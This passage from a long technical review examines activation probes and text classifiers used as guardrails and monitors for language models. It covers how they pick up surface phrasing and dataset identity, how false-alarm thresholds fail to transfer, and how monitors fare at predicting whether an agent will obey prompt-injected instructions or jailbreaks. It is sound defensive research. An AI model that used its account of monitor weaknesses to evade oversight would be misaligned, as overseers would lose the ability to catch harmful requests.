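The last row has the highest detection rates of the 14 combinations. In nine of them, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, which is worse than flagging prompts at random.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the probe's own boundary and give no AUROC, so it's mostly unclear how much of the loss a new threshold would recover. The first row is an exception, because a tenth of the Dolly prompts scored above the boundary and no HarmBench prompt did. Any threshold that flagged less than a tenth of Dolly would therefore also have missed all of HarmBench.

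### What the probes had learned

To find out what the probes were responding to, Wang and colleagues first compared them with a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words or short word sequences and treats each as a separate piece of evidence. A classifier like this, which uses only words or word fragments, is called a lexical baseline. On familiar data it scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. This doesn't prove that the probes also rely on words, but it shows that counting words is enough to do well on the test, so a probe's 99% on the same test is no evidence that activations add anything.

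The next experiment tested the probes on harmless questions, which the example above lacked. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with innocent ones and kept the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these "cleaned" prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning, most of the false alarms disappeared.

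| Model | Source of the prompts | Cleaned prompts flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues print these results as accuracies, where a cleaned prompt counts as correct if the probe passes it. (One sentence in their description of the experiment implies the opposite, but the paraphrasing results only make sense this way.)

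The cleaned prompts are strong evidence that phrasing alone can trigger these probes. The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't paraphrase the harmful originals. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including most of the harmful ones in HarmBench, so they may have classified the paraphrases as harmless only because the new wording no longer resembled the harmful training set. They might have done the same with a paraphrased bomb question.

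Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, but a question like that also has how-to phrasing, which was enough to trigger the probes in the test with cleaned prompts. Either way, a guardrail that flagged harmless prompts at these rates would be unusable for a software company.

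### How much of the collapse comes from the training pair?

Training a probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset does not prevent it from relying on phrasing. If every how-to question in the training data is harmful, how-to phrasing predicts harm in that data, and the probe will learn to use it. So the collapse might come from the choice of data rather than from probing itself.

Wang and colleagues checked several other explanations. They again used BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca to train probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models, then measured detection on AdvBench.

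| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

The middle of the three layers worked best for two models, but none of the nine probes detected even half of AdvBench. Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network on Gemma-3-4b also made little difference, and all the classifiers still flagged at least 70% of the cleaned prompts. Versions of the models without instruction tuning gave similar results, slightly better in two of three cases.

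Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial pattern-learning is inherent to probing. Their checks rule out a bad choice of layer or classifier as the main cause, but they don't support a claim that general, because none of them changes the narrow training data. In another experiment, the researchers asked three of the models whether each prompt was malicious, and the models classified at least 96.5% of every dataset correctly, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could therefore recognise harm in prompts that the probes missed.

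*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the best available test of the training-data explanation, using the same Llama model and the same final layer. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. They include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other material the model processes) and harmless text. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17, and then used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains a probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

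| Training data for the Llama-3.1-8B probe | Dolly, flagged | HarmBench, detected | AdvBench, detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Fomin's 16 other collections | 0.4% | 42.8% | 90.8% |

With broad training data, the collapse on AdvBench and the false alarms on Dolly nearly disappear. Fomin's sample prompts suggest why the narrow probes did so badly. The AdvBench sample is an instruction beginning "Suggest methods for", which looks like Alpaca, and the Dolly sample is a question about hardwood and softwood, which looks like ForbiddenQuestions. The broader data may not explain all of the improvement, because Fomin also had about a hundred times as many examples and used logistic regression. But the choice between BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions alone had changed the AdvBench result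 by 26 points, so the data clearly matter a lot.

The broadly trained probe still missed more than half of HarmBench. This is partly due to which token the probe uses. Fomin's probes used the last token of the user's message, and detection on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65% when they instead used the last token of the fixed text that precedes the model's answer. However, the same change cut detection from 71% to 29% on a collection of email attacks. The threshold probably explains another part of the misses. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports a similar evaluation on the same model, in which the AUROC for HarmBench, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was about 0.81, well above chance.

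### What leaving out a dataset reveals

Fomin's main result is that the Llama probe did worse on collections it hadn't been trained on. Its AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, where every collection contributes to both training and testing, but 0.912 when the probe was tested on collections left out of its training.

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
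| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Each figure in the last column comes from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes into one ranking. If one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, the combined figure is lower even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The combined figure therefore partly reflects the threshold problem, which AUROC normally does not measure.

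The averages also hide large differences between collections. On harmless business emails from the energy company Enron, the Llama probe had a false-positive rate of 0.8% when other Enron emails were in the training data and 17.4% when none were, though Fomin used different samples of the emails for the two figures. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, without having trained on any of them. The corresponding probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. The cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for both models and did not reveal these differences.

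To test whether probes could be recognising datasets, Fomin trained a classifier to predict which collection a prompt came from. Using the same activations as the Llama probe, it was right 89% of the time. Eleven of the 17 collections are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so for their prompts, recognising the collection is enough to get the label right. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap between the two ways of testing was 12.5 points among collections with a real mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which is larger than the overall gap.

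### Compliance detectors that ignore the rule

Banks and hospitals often want to check text against a written rule, such as a limit on how long they may keep personal data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited probes and guard models that do this. Their own probe is a difference of means fitted to as few as ten pairs of compliant and violating texts. Their main tests used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and OmniCompliance, a benchmark that covers 20 regulatory domains. Each case contains a rule and a description of what an organisation did. They removed a third field that stated the outcome, such as a fine.

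They then changed or deleted the rule, refitting the probe each time.

| Text given to the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The case with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| The case with no rule | 0.955 |
| The case with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| The rule with no case | 0.563 |

Sadhu and colleagues call this failure rule blindness. The table alone isn't enough to establish it, because the descriptions in OmniCompliance may reveal the answer, in which case even an ideal detector would do just as well without the rule. The researchers therefore built a set of 800 examples in which neither the rule nor the case alone is enough to determine the answer.

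One example concerns simplified checks on dormant bank accounts. The rule allows these checks for retail accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000. Using them on a retail account with $2,500 breaks the rule, while using them on an institutional account with the same balance complies. A second version of the rule swaps the two limits, which reverses both verdicts. Every rule and every case appears equally often with each verdict, so a lexical baseline scores exactly 0.5.

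Probes built on OmniCompliance scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on this set. The best probe trained on the new examples reached 0.67, on Qwen3-8B. Separate guard models did no better than the probes. Latent Policy Guard, designed to apply any written policy it receives, scored 0.535. In a related test, it cited the position of the right clause in a list of policies 91% to 95% of the time, but it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step, although the researchers tested step-by-step reasoning on only 160 examples.

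Moving a probe to a new domain usually means new rules as well as new vocabulary, and rules can also change within a domain, as Anthropic's did for cybersecurity. To update the probe, the operator has to refit it to examples labelled under the new rules rather than just supply the rules as text. Refitting helps only if the activations the probe uses contain the relevant distinction.

### Lexical baselines as a test of the benchmark

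A benchmark can't show whether a detector applies a rule if the words alone are enough to find the answer. Sadhu and colleagues checked seven public compliance benchmarks with a classifier that weights each word by how often it appears in a text and how rare it is in other texts. They judged that this classifier could solve four of the seven.

| Benchmark | Lexical baseline | Probe | Solvable from words alone? |
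|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | yes |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | yes |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | 0.871 | yes |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | yes |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | no |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | no |

Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench, but the style of its documents is still enough to predict the label, so careful labelling doesn't prevent the problem. In SafePyramid, a classifier can score above 0.90 from the text of the rule without seeing the conversation it is supposed to judge. The DynaBench baseline reached 0.982 when researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the benchmark's test set, but it performed near chance when they trained it on the official training set. Lexical baselines can therefore learn a dataset too, and testers should run them on unfamiliar data alongside the probe.

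OmniCompliance is harder to judge because the probe scores higher than the word-based classifier. But a direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews averaged 0.914 on the same task, which suggests that violations are described in a more negative tone. Before running the experiments, Sadhu and colleagues required the probe to clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains, and it did so in 11.

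They also found that an AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline, because a random direction scored 0.714 when they chose its best layer on validation data, as they had for the real probe. After they statistically removed the effects of vocabulary, tone, length and a measure of textual variety, the probe still scored 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions treated the same way. The activations do contain information beyond surface features, but much less than an AUROC of 0.95 suggests.

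### Transfer of the ranking and of the threshold

Sadhu and colleagues ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on 11 datasets, four about compliance and professional advice and seven about safety. The mean AUROC on the held-out dataset was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for a probe calibrated on that dataset. A lexical baseline trained on the same pooled data also averaged 0.728.

The tie is an average of very different results. The probe did better than the baseline on five datasets and worse on six. It scored 0.783 on OmniCompliance, where the baseline was close to chance at 0.523, and 0.549 on a set of legal questions, where the baseline reached 0.865. An operator with a new dataset wouldn't know beforehand which of these it resembles.

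The threshold transferred much worse than the ranking. When the researchers used one threshold across domains, the false-positive rate at a target detection rate of 95% rose to between 77% and 94%. They conclude that a deployer may reuse the direction within a related family of tasks but must set a new threshold for each domain.

The probes also failed to rank texts correctly across families. Probes fitted only to compliance data averaged 0.552 on the safety datasets, and probes fitted only to safety data averaged 0.476 on the compliance datasets. On finance questions, the safety probe scored 0.294, so it usually ranked the harmful text in a pair as the safer one.

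In contrast, moving between the 20 regulatory domains within OmniCompliance barely lowered performance. A probe calibrated on other domains scored 0.943, against 0.952 for one calibrated in place. The domains cover subjects as different as health privacy and cryptocurrency regulation, but their cases share a format and a way of describing violations. In these experiments, changing the source of the data lowered performance far more than changing the subject. A developer who tests a probe on new subjects from the same benchmark could therefore easily conclude that it transfers, even if it would fail on data from another source.

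### Is more varied training data the remedy?

Those who favour probes can reply that all this is an argument against narrow training data. If harmful and harmless prompts come from many sources, no single habit of phrasing separates them, and the probe has to learn something closer to harm. Good evidence supports part of this reply. Broader training data raised detection on AdvBench from at most 42% to 91%. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out training examples that could be classified from a few words, and they also got good results on outside datasets. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini probes also found gains from more varied training data. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ only in the harm address the same problem more directly.

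Wang and colleagues can't settle the question, because they trained each probe on a single harmful dataset. Their results show how badly a narrowly trained probe can fail, but not how a broadly trained one would perform. A deployer who downloads a probe with no account of its training data should still take those failures seriously.

The compliance audit does include broad training data, but pooling datasets helped less than one might hope. Sadhu and colleagues also published results for probes calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. For each of the 11 datasets, the best single outside source gave a higher AUROC than the pool of ten. On ToxicChat, a probe calibrated only on the safety dataset Aegis 1.0 scored 0.865, while the pooled probe scored 0.706. This isn't a usable method, because nobody could have known in advance which source to pick, but it suggests that relevance matters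 more than the number of sources. Adding more examples from the same sources raised the mean AUROC only slightly, from 0.707 with ten pairs per source to 0.728 with the full pool.

This may partly be a weakness of the difference of means, which averages all the sources into a single direction. Sources that point in different directions can cancel, whereas logistic regression can give less weight to components that differ between sources. The small model may also have contributed. The audit shows that pooling does not sufficiently fix this simple kind of probe, but not how well pooling works for better ones.

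Fomin's logistic-regression probes had more varied data and larger models, but they still lost 8 to 17 points of AUROC on new datasets. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including rebalancing the data and training against a classifier that tries to identify the dataset. The best raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets made results worse by 1.75 points on average, although detection improved by 21 points on one collection of attacks and fell by 34 on another. The signals for dataset and harm apparently overlap, so removing one damages the other. Fomin doesn't claim to have shown that relying on dataset-specific shortcuts causes the drop on new datasets, since removing 14 suspect features from a related classifier barely changed its results.

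None of these studies varies the number of sources while holding the number of examples fixed, so there is no reliable estimate of how much each additional source helps. Leave-one-dataset-out scores also depend on whether the remaining sources include datasets very similar to the omitted one. A good score may therefore not carry over to a hospital's traffic, which may not resemble any public dataset.

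David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message, and took the activation at the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average AUROC on datasets left out of training by almost 4 points, and the figure for HarmBench rose from 81 to 91 on a 100-point scale. The instruction worked about as well when the labels were "A" and "B" as when they were "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore claim only that the request to classify makes the activations easier to separate across datasets, not that the probe detects harmfulness. The gains were small on a Qwen model that already scored well. The wording also needs testing, because an instruction merely to read the message carefully reduced the Llama probe's score on one collection from 83 to 63.

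Replacing the probe with a text classifier doesn't avoid the problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that defences built by fine-tuning language models also often respond to surface patterns that resemble an attack. In Fomin's comparison, Meta's LlamaGuard detected 97% of plainly harmful requests and the probe detected 65%, at false-positive rates of 3.0% and 3.7%. LlamaGuard detected 29% of jailbreaks, while the probe detected 60%.

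## The case for reusing a probe only after testing its alarms

A probe that ranks texts well in a new domain can still raise far too many false alarms there, because its threshold was set on harmless texts of another kind. In the compliance data of Sadhu and colleagues, the ranking carried over almost intact from one regulatory domain to another. But a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain gave a rate of 7% in the other for the median pair of domains, and more than 25% for the worst 5% of pairs.

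The same thing happens when a probe moves from test prompts to real users' messages. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) trained logistic-regression probes on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts for each of four open chat models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, then ran the probes on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. Afterwards they set the thresholds again using other ToxicChat prompts. The detection columns in the table below show averages over twelve families of jailbreaks.

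| Model | ToxicChat flagged, Dolly threshold | Detected, Dolly threshold | Detected, ToxicChat threshold for 5% | Detected, ToxicChat threshold for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Dolly was a poor choice for calibration because 300 of the harmless training prompts also came from it, so other Dolly prompts received unusually low scores. Developers can easily make this mistake because they usually have more data from the training sources than from anywhere else. New thresholds brought false alarms back to about 5% or less, but it also became clear that much of the earlier detection had depended on flagging too many harmless users. For some families of jailbreaks, the results were even worse than the averages. On Llama-2, the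 probe had an AUROC of 0.88 for one family but caught only 0.2% of it at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

Gao argues from this kind of gap that operators use a probe at a particular threshold, so its alarms at that threshold need to be validated separately from its AUROC.

### What a probe result can establish

Gao sorts claims about a probe into three levels, and a claim at one level doesn't follow from evidence for the level below.

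| Claim | Gao's name for it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The information can be read from the activations | Representation accessibility | A probe fixed in advance ranks new examples well |
| The probe adds to what a text classifier predicts | Restricted predictive value | A gain over a capable text-based comparator, with a confidence interval above zero |
| The alarms can be relied on | Alarm-policy validity | A threshold set on separate data, false alarms within budget on the test data, a minimum detection rate and enough harmful cases to measure it |

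The text classifier used for comparison has to receive everything the model had processed when the probe scored it. If a probe scores an agent just after it opens an email, but the classifier receives only the user's original request, the probe may outperform the classifier simply because it had more text to work with.

A typical interpretability paper fits a linear probe and reports only its accuracy or AUROC on held-out examples, which supports only the claim that the information is readable. Alain and Bengio's layer-by-layer error rates support this claim, which was all their question required. Adding a lexical baseline can support the claim about prediction, though Sadhu and colleagues' probe fell just short of their own test of this kind. Anthropic's shadow deployment is one of the few sources of evidence about alarms, but it didn't measure misses.

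### Why activations hold no more information than the text

The activations are the result of a fixed computation on the text. Anyone who has the text and a copy of the model can compute them, so any decision based on the activations is also a decision that someone could make from the text. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality. With $X$ the text, $A = f(X)$ the activations and $Y$ the label,

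$$I(Y;A) \le I(Y;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, an earlier language model. They showed that the two sides are equal if no two sentences produce the same activations, because the sentence can then be recovered from them. The text in this argument has to include everything that the model processed, such as hidden instructions from the operator. A classifier that sees only the user's message could be missing information that the activations do hold.

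Probes can be useful all the same, because mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It holds the same information as the decrypted one, but a reader can use only the latter. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted classifiers:

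$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average penalty, $-\log p$, that any classifier in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve with $X$ as input, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without it. Computation on $X$ can increase the difference, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$.

The rule about dormant bank accounts from Sadhu and colleagues' test is an example. Let $r = 1$ if the rule is the version with swapped limits, and $a = 1$ if the account is institutional. With a balance of $2,500, the simplified check breaks the rule exactly when $r = a$. If the four combinations are equally common, logistic regression on $r$ and $a$ can do no better than give each one a score of 0.5. Its average penalty is 1 bit, the same as without any input, so the usable information is zero. If a language model has computed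 whether $r$ equals $a$ and stored the answer in its activations, logistic regression on those activations can get every case right, and the usable information is 1 bit. Probes trained on examples like this reached an AUROC of at most 0.67, so the activations they used evidently made only part of this information usable.

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi claim that activations give a defender something an outside attacker lacks. This advantage is therefore the result of a large computation that the attacker may be unable to repeat, not extra evidence about the request. A large enough text classifier could in principle do as well, but it would need more computation. By contrast, Gao found that recording one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to single requests and 0.067% to requests processed in batches of eight.

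### From one check to a whole task

A false-positive rate can also mislead because it depends on whether one counts calls or tasks. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may call the model many times, and a probe may score each call. A single false alarm can interrupt the whole task, so even a low rate per call can interrupt many tasks.

Suppose a harmless task gives the probe $n$ chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability $p$ and independent of the others. One check passes without an alarm with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

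$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| False-alarm rate per check | 1 check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Checks within one task usually aren't independent, because an odd document that triggers one alarm is likely to trigger another. The task-level rate is $p$ if the checks always agree and rises to $np$, capped at 100%, if no two false alarms fall in the same task. With ten checks and a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the task-level rate can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and testing checks one at a time can't narrow that range.

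An operator can avoid the problem by calibrating the threshold on whole tasks rather than individual checks. For each harmless task in the calibration set, the operator keeps only the probe's highest score, then sets the threshold from these maxima. This accounts for the dependence between checks without requiring an estimate of it.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Suppose an operator wants a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ and accepts a probability $\delta$ that the true rate is higher. The calibration set contains $m$ independent harmless units (requests or whole tasks). The most cautious threshold the operator can take from these data is the highest score in the set, so that only higher scores raise an alarm.

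Let $c$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all harmless units exceeds. The threshold is too low only if it falls below $c$, which happens only if all $m$ calibration scores fall below $c$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance that they all do is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

(The inequality reverses because $\log(1-\alpha)$ is negative.) With fewer examples than this, even the highest calibration score isn't high enough to serve as the threshold, so Gao's procedure sets no threshold and raises no alarms. Gao credits the approach to Tong, Feng and Li (2018), *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*, which was aimed at uses such as disease diagnosis and spam detection.

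| Maximum false-positive rate | Harmless units for 95% confidence | Harmless units for a guarantee on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

The last column is for a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a study of how to test whether a model has memorised a text, gives the smallest rate that $N$ harmless examples can certify in this way as $1/(N+1)$. With 19 examples that rate is 5%, but the chance that a particular threshold has a true rate above 5% is $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice between guarantees for monitors that check a model's output as it appears, and notes that the stronger guarantee requires a more cautious threshold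 and typically more data.

The figures for 95% confidence are minimums. With exactly 59 examples, the threshold is the highest harmless score, so a single outlier can raise it. A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold with the same confidence. For a 5% limit, Gao could use the second-highest score among 100 harmless units or the twelfth-highest among 372. Extra harmless data can therefore improve detection.

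The units must also be independent. An operator might learn little more from a hundred messages in one long conversation than from one message, and ten runs of the same task count as one unit.

The derivation uses no harmful texts, so the guarantee can hold even when the detection rate is zero. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in monitors that predict an agent's failures from the text of its actions. With thresholds set for 10% false alarms, 25 of the 48 monitor runs raised no alerts on the test data. The monitors sorted situations into only a few levels of risk, and successful agent runs reached the highest level so often that alerting even at that level alone would have exceeded the false alarm limit.

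The derivation also assumes that calibration and deployment units come from the same distribution. If a hospital calibrates on questions from patients and then opens the system to its doctors, the 59 examples guarantee nothing about the doctors' questions, and adding more patient questions wouldn't help. A new version of the model also breaks the assumption, even if the questions stay the same. A threshold with an error rate well below the limit may still work on different data. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system that checks medical summaries for omissions and other errors, moved thresholds between datasets. The error rate stayed within a 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds' original error rates were well below the limit, and this margin absorbed much of the shift. The paper still recommends recalibrating in a new domain, because the formal guarantee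 no longer applies and the old threshold isn't efficient there.

### Gao's four tests

Gao applied these standards to four prediction tasks. The first used the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. The second was to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request before it began its answer. In the third, from the AgentDojo benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked as an agent and encountered instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The fourth was to predict failures of a browser agent in SuiteCRM, a customer-management program.

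For each task, Gao compared monitors that used text, activations, or both. The text monitor was a lexical classifier for the high-stakes conversations. For the other tasks, it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, which made it a strong baseline but one that needed considerable compute. Gao set the thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | 5% setting: false alarms | 5% setting: detected | 10% setting: false alarms | 10% setting: detected |
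|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes, activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes, both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| Refusals, activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Refusals, both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
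| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, text and last-token activation | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |

Activations clearly helped with the first two tasks. At the 5% setting, adding them to the text monitor raised detection by 26 points for high-stakes conversations and by 11 points for refusals. Some requests in the refusal test also appeared in its training data, but the gain was still 8 points after Gao removed them. At the 10% setting, the gain for high-stakes conversations was too small to distinguish from chance.

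Another experiment on refusals shows how a developer who relies on AUROC can choose the wrong probe. Gao trained a version to do well only at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection much worse.

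Gao calculated the AgentDojo false-alarm and detection rates per case rather than per attempt, which is unusual. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe attempts and as a detection if it flagged any of the unsafe ones. Of the 82 cases that reached the point where the monitor took its score, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 counted towards both rates. This method suits a system that retries its tasks. It also helps explain how the monitor can have an AUROC of 0.922 and detect nothing, because that AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to exceed the highest score among the safe attempts in nearly every case.

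The paper labels the support insufficient because only 38 cases had an unsafe attempt, and Gao had required 40. The mean-activation monitor caught none of the 38. Even if there had been two more cases and it had caught both, its detection rate would have been only 5%. At the 95% level, zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, so the result shows very poor detection but doesn't prove that the monitor detects nothing.

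The mean-activation monitor was a secondary analysis, and it raised no false alarms at either setting. The overshoot at the 10% setting came from the other three monitors, which flagged 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms from the last-token monitor would have been about 0.2%. The two sets of cases therefore differed in some way that affected the false-alarm rate, even though they shared the same benchmark, agent and code. The overshoot is much less clear with fewer attempts. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and set new thresholds, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate was 11.8%, and with the first five attempts it was 10.6%. An operator whose agent runs each task once shouldn't expect either the 20% false-alarm rate or the detection rates in the table.

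For the browser agent, the AUROC was 0.874 with activations and 0.850 with text. The calibration set contained only 23 independent harmless units, and the formula requires 29 for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, so Gao doesn't count its false-positive rate of zero as a success.

None of the four tasks supported the claim that the alarms can be relied on. The high-stakes conversation and refusal tasks reached the level of improved prediction, while the two agent tasks showed only that the information was readable. The study's rules partly determined this outcome. Gao required at least 80% detection at both settings, which the paper calls a project rule, not a universal one, and refusals came within two points of that requirement at the 10% setting. Gao also hadn't set a minimum number of test cases in advance for the first two tasks,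 so they couldn't reach the highest level whatever their results. The study therefore shows how to reject weak claims about alarms but has no example of a probe that passes. The text monitors also missed the 80% requirement, so the results are a reason to test any classifier's alarms, not to prefer text monitors.

### Deployers with little data

A small clinic or charity could object that these standards would leave it with no guardrail. It might have 23 reviewed cases, as Gao had for the browser agent, and a monitor that never raises an alarm protects nobody. It could add that the certificate concerns false alarms, which are a nuisance, whereas going without a guardrail lets harm go unnoticed.

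The objection is a good one when an alarm only sends the case to a person or a second classifier. A false-alarm limit of 10% may be acceptable there, and 29 independent harmless cases are enough to certify it. Harmless cases are also the easiest to collect, although a full validation requires harmful ones too. The objection is much weaker when an alarm blocks the user, because a clinic that refuses a fifth of its patients' legitimate questions will probably switch the guardrail off.

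A deployer with too little data to set a threshold can still use the probe to rank cases for review. If the clinic receives 2,000 requests a day and its staff can check 20, they check the 20 with the highest scores. This limits false alarms to 20 a day, and the probe is useful as long as it ranks harmful requests higher than chance would.

Sadhu and colleagues' results suggest that this takes few labels. With ten labelled pairs from the target domain, their probe reached an average AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.888 for two pairs and 0.947 for twenty, and the choice of which ten pairs to use made little difference. The benchmark was easy, as its high lexical baseline shows. When they instead drew ten pairs in total from a mixture of other sources and tested on a new source, the average AUROC was 0.556, barely better than chance. The pairs can cover a different subject, since moving a probe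 between the benchmark's regulatory domains barely reduced its performance, but they should come from texts similar in kind to the deployer's own.

A probe that ranks answers only weakly can still help choose among them. Sadhu and colleagues had a model write several answers to each of 541 prompts whose instructions could be checked automatically, and used the probe to pick one. The chosen answers followed the instructions 5.2 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones, although the AUROC among answers to the same prompt was only 0.62, which is far too weak to use for blocking requests. The gain disappeared when they simulated an attacker who could optimise answers against the probe's score, so ranking offers no protection against someone with that access.

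When the probe ranks requests for review, the model may already have answered a harmful one by the time staff see it. Even with a good AUROC, the top 20 may not contain the harmful requests, as the mean-activation monitor on AgentDojo showed. The clinic can check this by also reviewing 20 random requests and comparing how many harmful ones each group contains, though harmful requests may be so rare that the comparison takes months. The harmless requests in the random group can later serve as a calibration set, unlike those in the top 20, which the probe selected for their high scores.

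## Can a probe separate harmful requests from legitimate work on the same subject?

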